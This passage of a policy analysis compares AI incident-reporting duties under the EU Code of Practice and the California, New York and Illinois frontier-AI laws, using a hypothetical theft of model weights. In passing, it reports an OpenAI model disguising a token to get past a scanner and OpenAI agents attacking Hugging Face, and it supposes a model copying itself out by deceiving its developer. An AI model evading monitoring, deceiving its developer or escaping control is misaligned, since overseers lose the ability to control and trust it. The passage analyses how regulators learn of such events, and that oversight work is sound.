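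The company can leave the root-cause analysis for later. It updates the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. All these reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Code's incident rules set no deadline for telling the victim.

### What counts as an incident in California

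The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

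Under California's law, only deception can count as a reportable incident before any harm has occurred. If criminals used a model in a cyberattack that caused $400 million in damage but injured nobody, the developer would generally not have to report it in California, because the damage would be below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Under the European Code, the developer would have to report it within five days.

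Even the deception rule leaves much to the company's judgement. The OpenAI model that disguised an authentication token to get past a scanner was arguably deceiving its developer during ordinary work. OpenAI would have had to report this only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI itself would have made that assessment.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The 15-day report only has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, and developers can add to it later. California requires much less information than Europe does, even though it allows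 more time for most incidents.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The office or the state's attorney general may pass reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. According to CalMatters (2025), even lawmakers may receive redacted versions.

The public cannot use records requests to get incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks, or the reports that employees make under the law's whistleblower protections. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That concern justifies secrecy until the company repairs a weakness, but the exemption has no end date, so it still applies after the repair.

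### Faster reporting in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive incident reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both states largely copied California's definition of catastrophic risk but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

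| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | Developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
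| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Ordinary recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Public-records requests | Incident reports exempt | Incident reports exempt | Certain information exempt |

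The wording that sets when New York's clock starts, given in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), matters almost as much as the shorter deadline. A company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating, but this is harder to argue where a reasonable belief is enough. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the 72 hours in Illinois also start once a company has facts that support such a belief.

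Illinois developers must report incidents to two offices, which makes it less likely that a report will go unread. As in California, the report needs only four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must also commission independent audits, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. An auditor might find an incident that the company missed or misclassified.

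In both California and New York, a state office can let developers follow a future federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if it decides the federal rule is at least equivalent. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government. California could accept a federal rule that doesn't require developers to send the state anything, and its officials might then stop hearing about incidents directly.

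### A theft that has hurt nobody

Suppose that on Monday, 1 March 2027, a company's security staff discover that an outsider has copied the weights of a new model. Employees have been using the model for three weeks, but the company has not released it. Nobody has yet used the stolen model to cause harm. The company has signed the European Code and is subject to all three state laws.

Under the European Code, the company has until Saturday, 6 March, to send its first report to the AI Office and any relevant national authorities. The Code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Its definition also covers unauthorised access to weights, so the company must report even if it is unsure whether the intruder finished copying the file.

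The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development before release, so using a model only internally does not by itself remove the duty to report. A company might still dispute this for a prototype that it never intended to put on the European market. It is also hard to decide when a theft is resolved and the company can send its final report, because even after repairing its security and assessing the new risks, it cannot make the thief return every copy.

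In California, the company does not have to file an incident report, because the theft has not led to death or injury and so does not qualify as a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. Even if the company learned that the thief planned to attack a hospital the next day, this rule would not require it to warn anyone until the theft had killed or injured someone.

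If the model had instead copied itself out by deceiving its developer, and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to report by 16 March. If a human thief used the stolen model to injure someone in June, the 15 days would start when the developer discovered that the theft had led to the injury, months after the thief took the model.

SB 53 does impose some duties on the company before anyone is hurt. A large developer must publish and follow its procedures for protecting unreleased weights, and it must not materially mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company could legally say nothing about the theft, but it would risk a penalty if it publicly claimed that the weights were secure. Its next summary of risks from internal use might mention the theft, but that summary could be weeks away.

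An employee could warn the state sooner. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general or a federal authority, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who thought the thief could help someone build a biological weapon might be protected, but would have to make that difficult legal judgement while the company's lawyers advised silence.

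In New York and Illinois, the company would have to report by Thursday, 4 March, if a theft without injuries counts as a critical safety incident. If their definitions require death or injury, as California's does, the company would have no duty to report there either. New York's amendment aligned some of its key definitions with California's.

The incident rules name only public authorities as recipients, although others could use the warning. Other developers could check whether the same intruder had entered their systems, and an AI security institute could test what the stolen model can do without its filters. If the model was good at hacking, hospital and power grid operators would want to know that a criminal might have it. A member of the Frontier Model Forum could warn the other members under their voluntary agreement, but the incident rules do not require it to.

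Officials can warn likely targets and ask for tests only if they hear about a theft, and these steps are most useful before the thief uses the model. There is a case for California's approach, since many thefts may never lead to injury and state officials cannot retrieve a stolen file. But the state already keeps incident reports confidential, so requiring one for any confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights would place little burden on the company.

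### Objections to definitions and deadlines

The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions to refer to specific thresholds or kinds of harm, and wants the companies that must report to help write them. If a definition is vague, two companies may treat the same event differently, and officials cannot compare their reports. This is a fair criticism of parts of the European Code. The Code does not set a numerical threshold for a "serious" cybersecurity breach, and a model can contribute "indirectly" to many attacks. Criminals may use a popular chatbot to write deceptive emails every day, and its developer could not usefully report each one separately.

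The Code partly protects against a flood of reports. Companies can combine similar incidents from the same reporting period, and the detail required depends on the incident's severity. The AI Office could also publish examples of breaches that do and do not count.

California's definition is closer to what the Forum asks for, because a death or $1 billion in damage is fairly easy to recognise. But it still doesn't cover the stolen weights. A definition can include events that precede harm and still be precise, since the theft of a frontier model's weights is a very specific event. Lawmakers could list a few such events without requiring companies to report every anomaly.

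The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause or measured the full impact, because companies would send unreliable reports or struggle to finish their investigations in time. This objection is weaker against the rules in Europe and the three American states. The European Code postpones the root-cause analysis and lets a company record what it does not yet know. California, New York and Illinois require only a short statement at first. Describing the chain of events within two days could be hard, but an incomplete account can still help officials contain the damage.

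Officials also have to treat early reports as provisional. OpenAI's first public notice in July was wrong about why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it correctly said the agents were its own. If regulators punished honest mistakes in a first report, companies would have a reason to say as little as possible. Under the European Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should help.

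The Forum's other concern is that voluntary sharing could trigger a legal duty. Suppose one developer tells another about an internet address that a thief has used. The second developer searches its records and finds that someone at that address copied its model's weights. Under the European Code, the second developer then has five days to report the theft, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that it not receive such warnings.

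In this example, though, the theft creates the duty to report, and the company would have had the same duty if its own staff had found the intruder. Exempting anything learned through voluntary sharing would let a company avoid reporting a serious incident because a competitor noticed it first. It would be better for regulators to offer a narrower protection, such as promising not to treat the exchange of a warning as an incident in itself or use a company's participation as evidence of poor security. Companies could then share a suspicious address or an unused jailbreak without expecting a formal investigation.

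### Deciding which reports matter first

While the Forum worries that governments may receive too many reports, *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report of November 2026, also raises the risk that they will receive too little information. It calls on California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It predicts that incidents like the year's break-ins will become more frequent and serious as models improve.

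Carnegie sees SB 53 as a way to give governments better evidence about AI before they write further rules. Defining incidents mainly by deaths and injuries works against this purpose, because governments then get most of the evidence after the harm. The Forum would send near misses through voluntary channels, but a state that wants to improve its law needs to see at least some of them.

Carnegie advises California to work out early how it will triage information about incidents, or decide what needs attention first. It lists this among the design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, who helped write the advice, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so it may well reach the people who handle the reports.

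SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. That discretion makes sense for complaints about a rude chatbot, but the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Under SB 53, a company in Hugging Face's position would presumably report as a member of the public, and the office would not have to read its report. The office could separate such reports from ordinary complaints by quickly checking for evidence of an intrusion.

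New York's law offers a more useful starting point. It suggests that officials deciding whether to pass a report to another part of government might consider factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate. Staff could use the same factors to decide which reports to read first. A theft of model weights yesterday may be more urgent than a fatal accident whose cause the company has already removed, because the thief still has the model.

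The form developers fill in should support these decisions. The four items the state laws require do not include whether the danger is continuing or who could reduce it. California could ask for both in the same short report. It could also ask what the developer recommends, as the European Code does. Without these answers, an official with no technical background might have to work out from a few sentences whether to call the police, an AI security institute or a software company.

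In an emergency, all three state laws require the developer to send the 24-hour warning to an authority that is "appropriate" for the incident, and the developer has to choose which one. A local police department could respond to a threat against a building, but would probably not know what to do about a model copying itself between data centres. Each state could publish a list of contacts for different kinds of emergency, with one office on duty at all hours to redirect reports that go to the wrong place.

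### What the public record shows

Developers and members of the public can already report incidents to California through a secure portal linked from the Office of Emergency Services' web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers also use the portal to submit their summaries of risks from internal use. The page gives no count of the reports received.

In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed the office's first yearly report as due on 1 January 2027, with none yet filed. The report, which should be the first official account of the incidents, will be anonymised and sent to the Legislature and the governor. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If it has reviewed only one or two incidents, it may be able to say very little without revealing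 which company was involved.

New York's first yearly report is not due until January 2028. The European Code's incident rules do not provide for a public summary, so Europeans may hear about a stolen model only if the company, an authority or a journalist decides to tell them.

Enforcement in California would be easier to see than an incident report, because the attorney general has to bring a civil case to recover a penalty. According to IRMI, New York's attorney general also enforces that state's law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. BillTrack50 reports that Illinois does not allow private suits either. A company that hides an incident therefore risks enforcement mainly if an employee, a victim or an auditor alerts the state.

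California's penalty is also small. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty does not apply to them.
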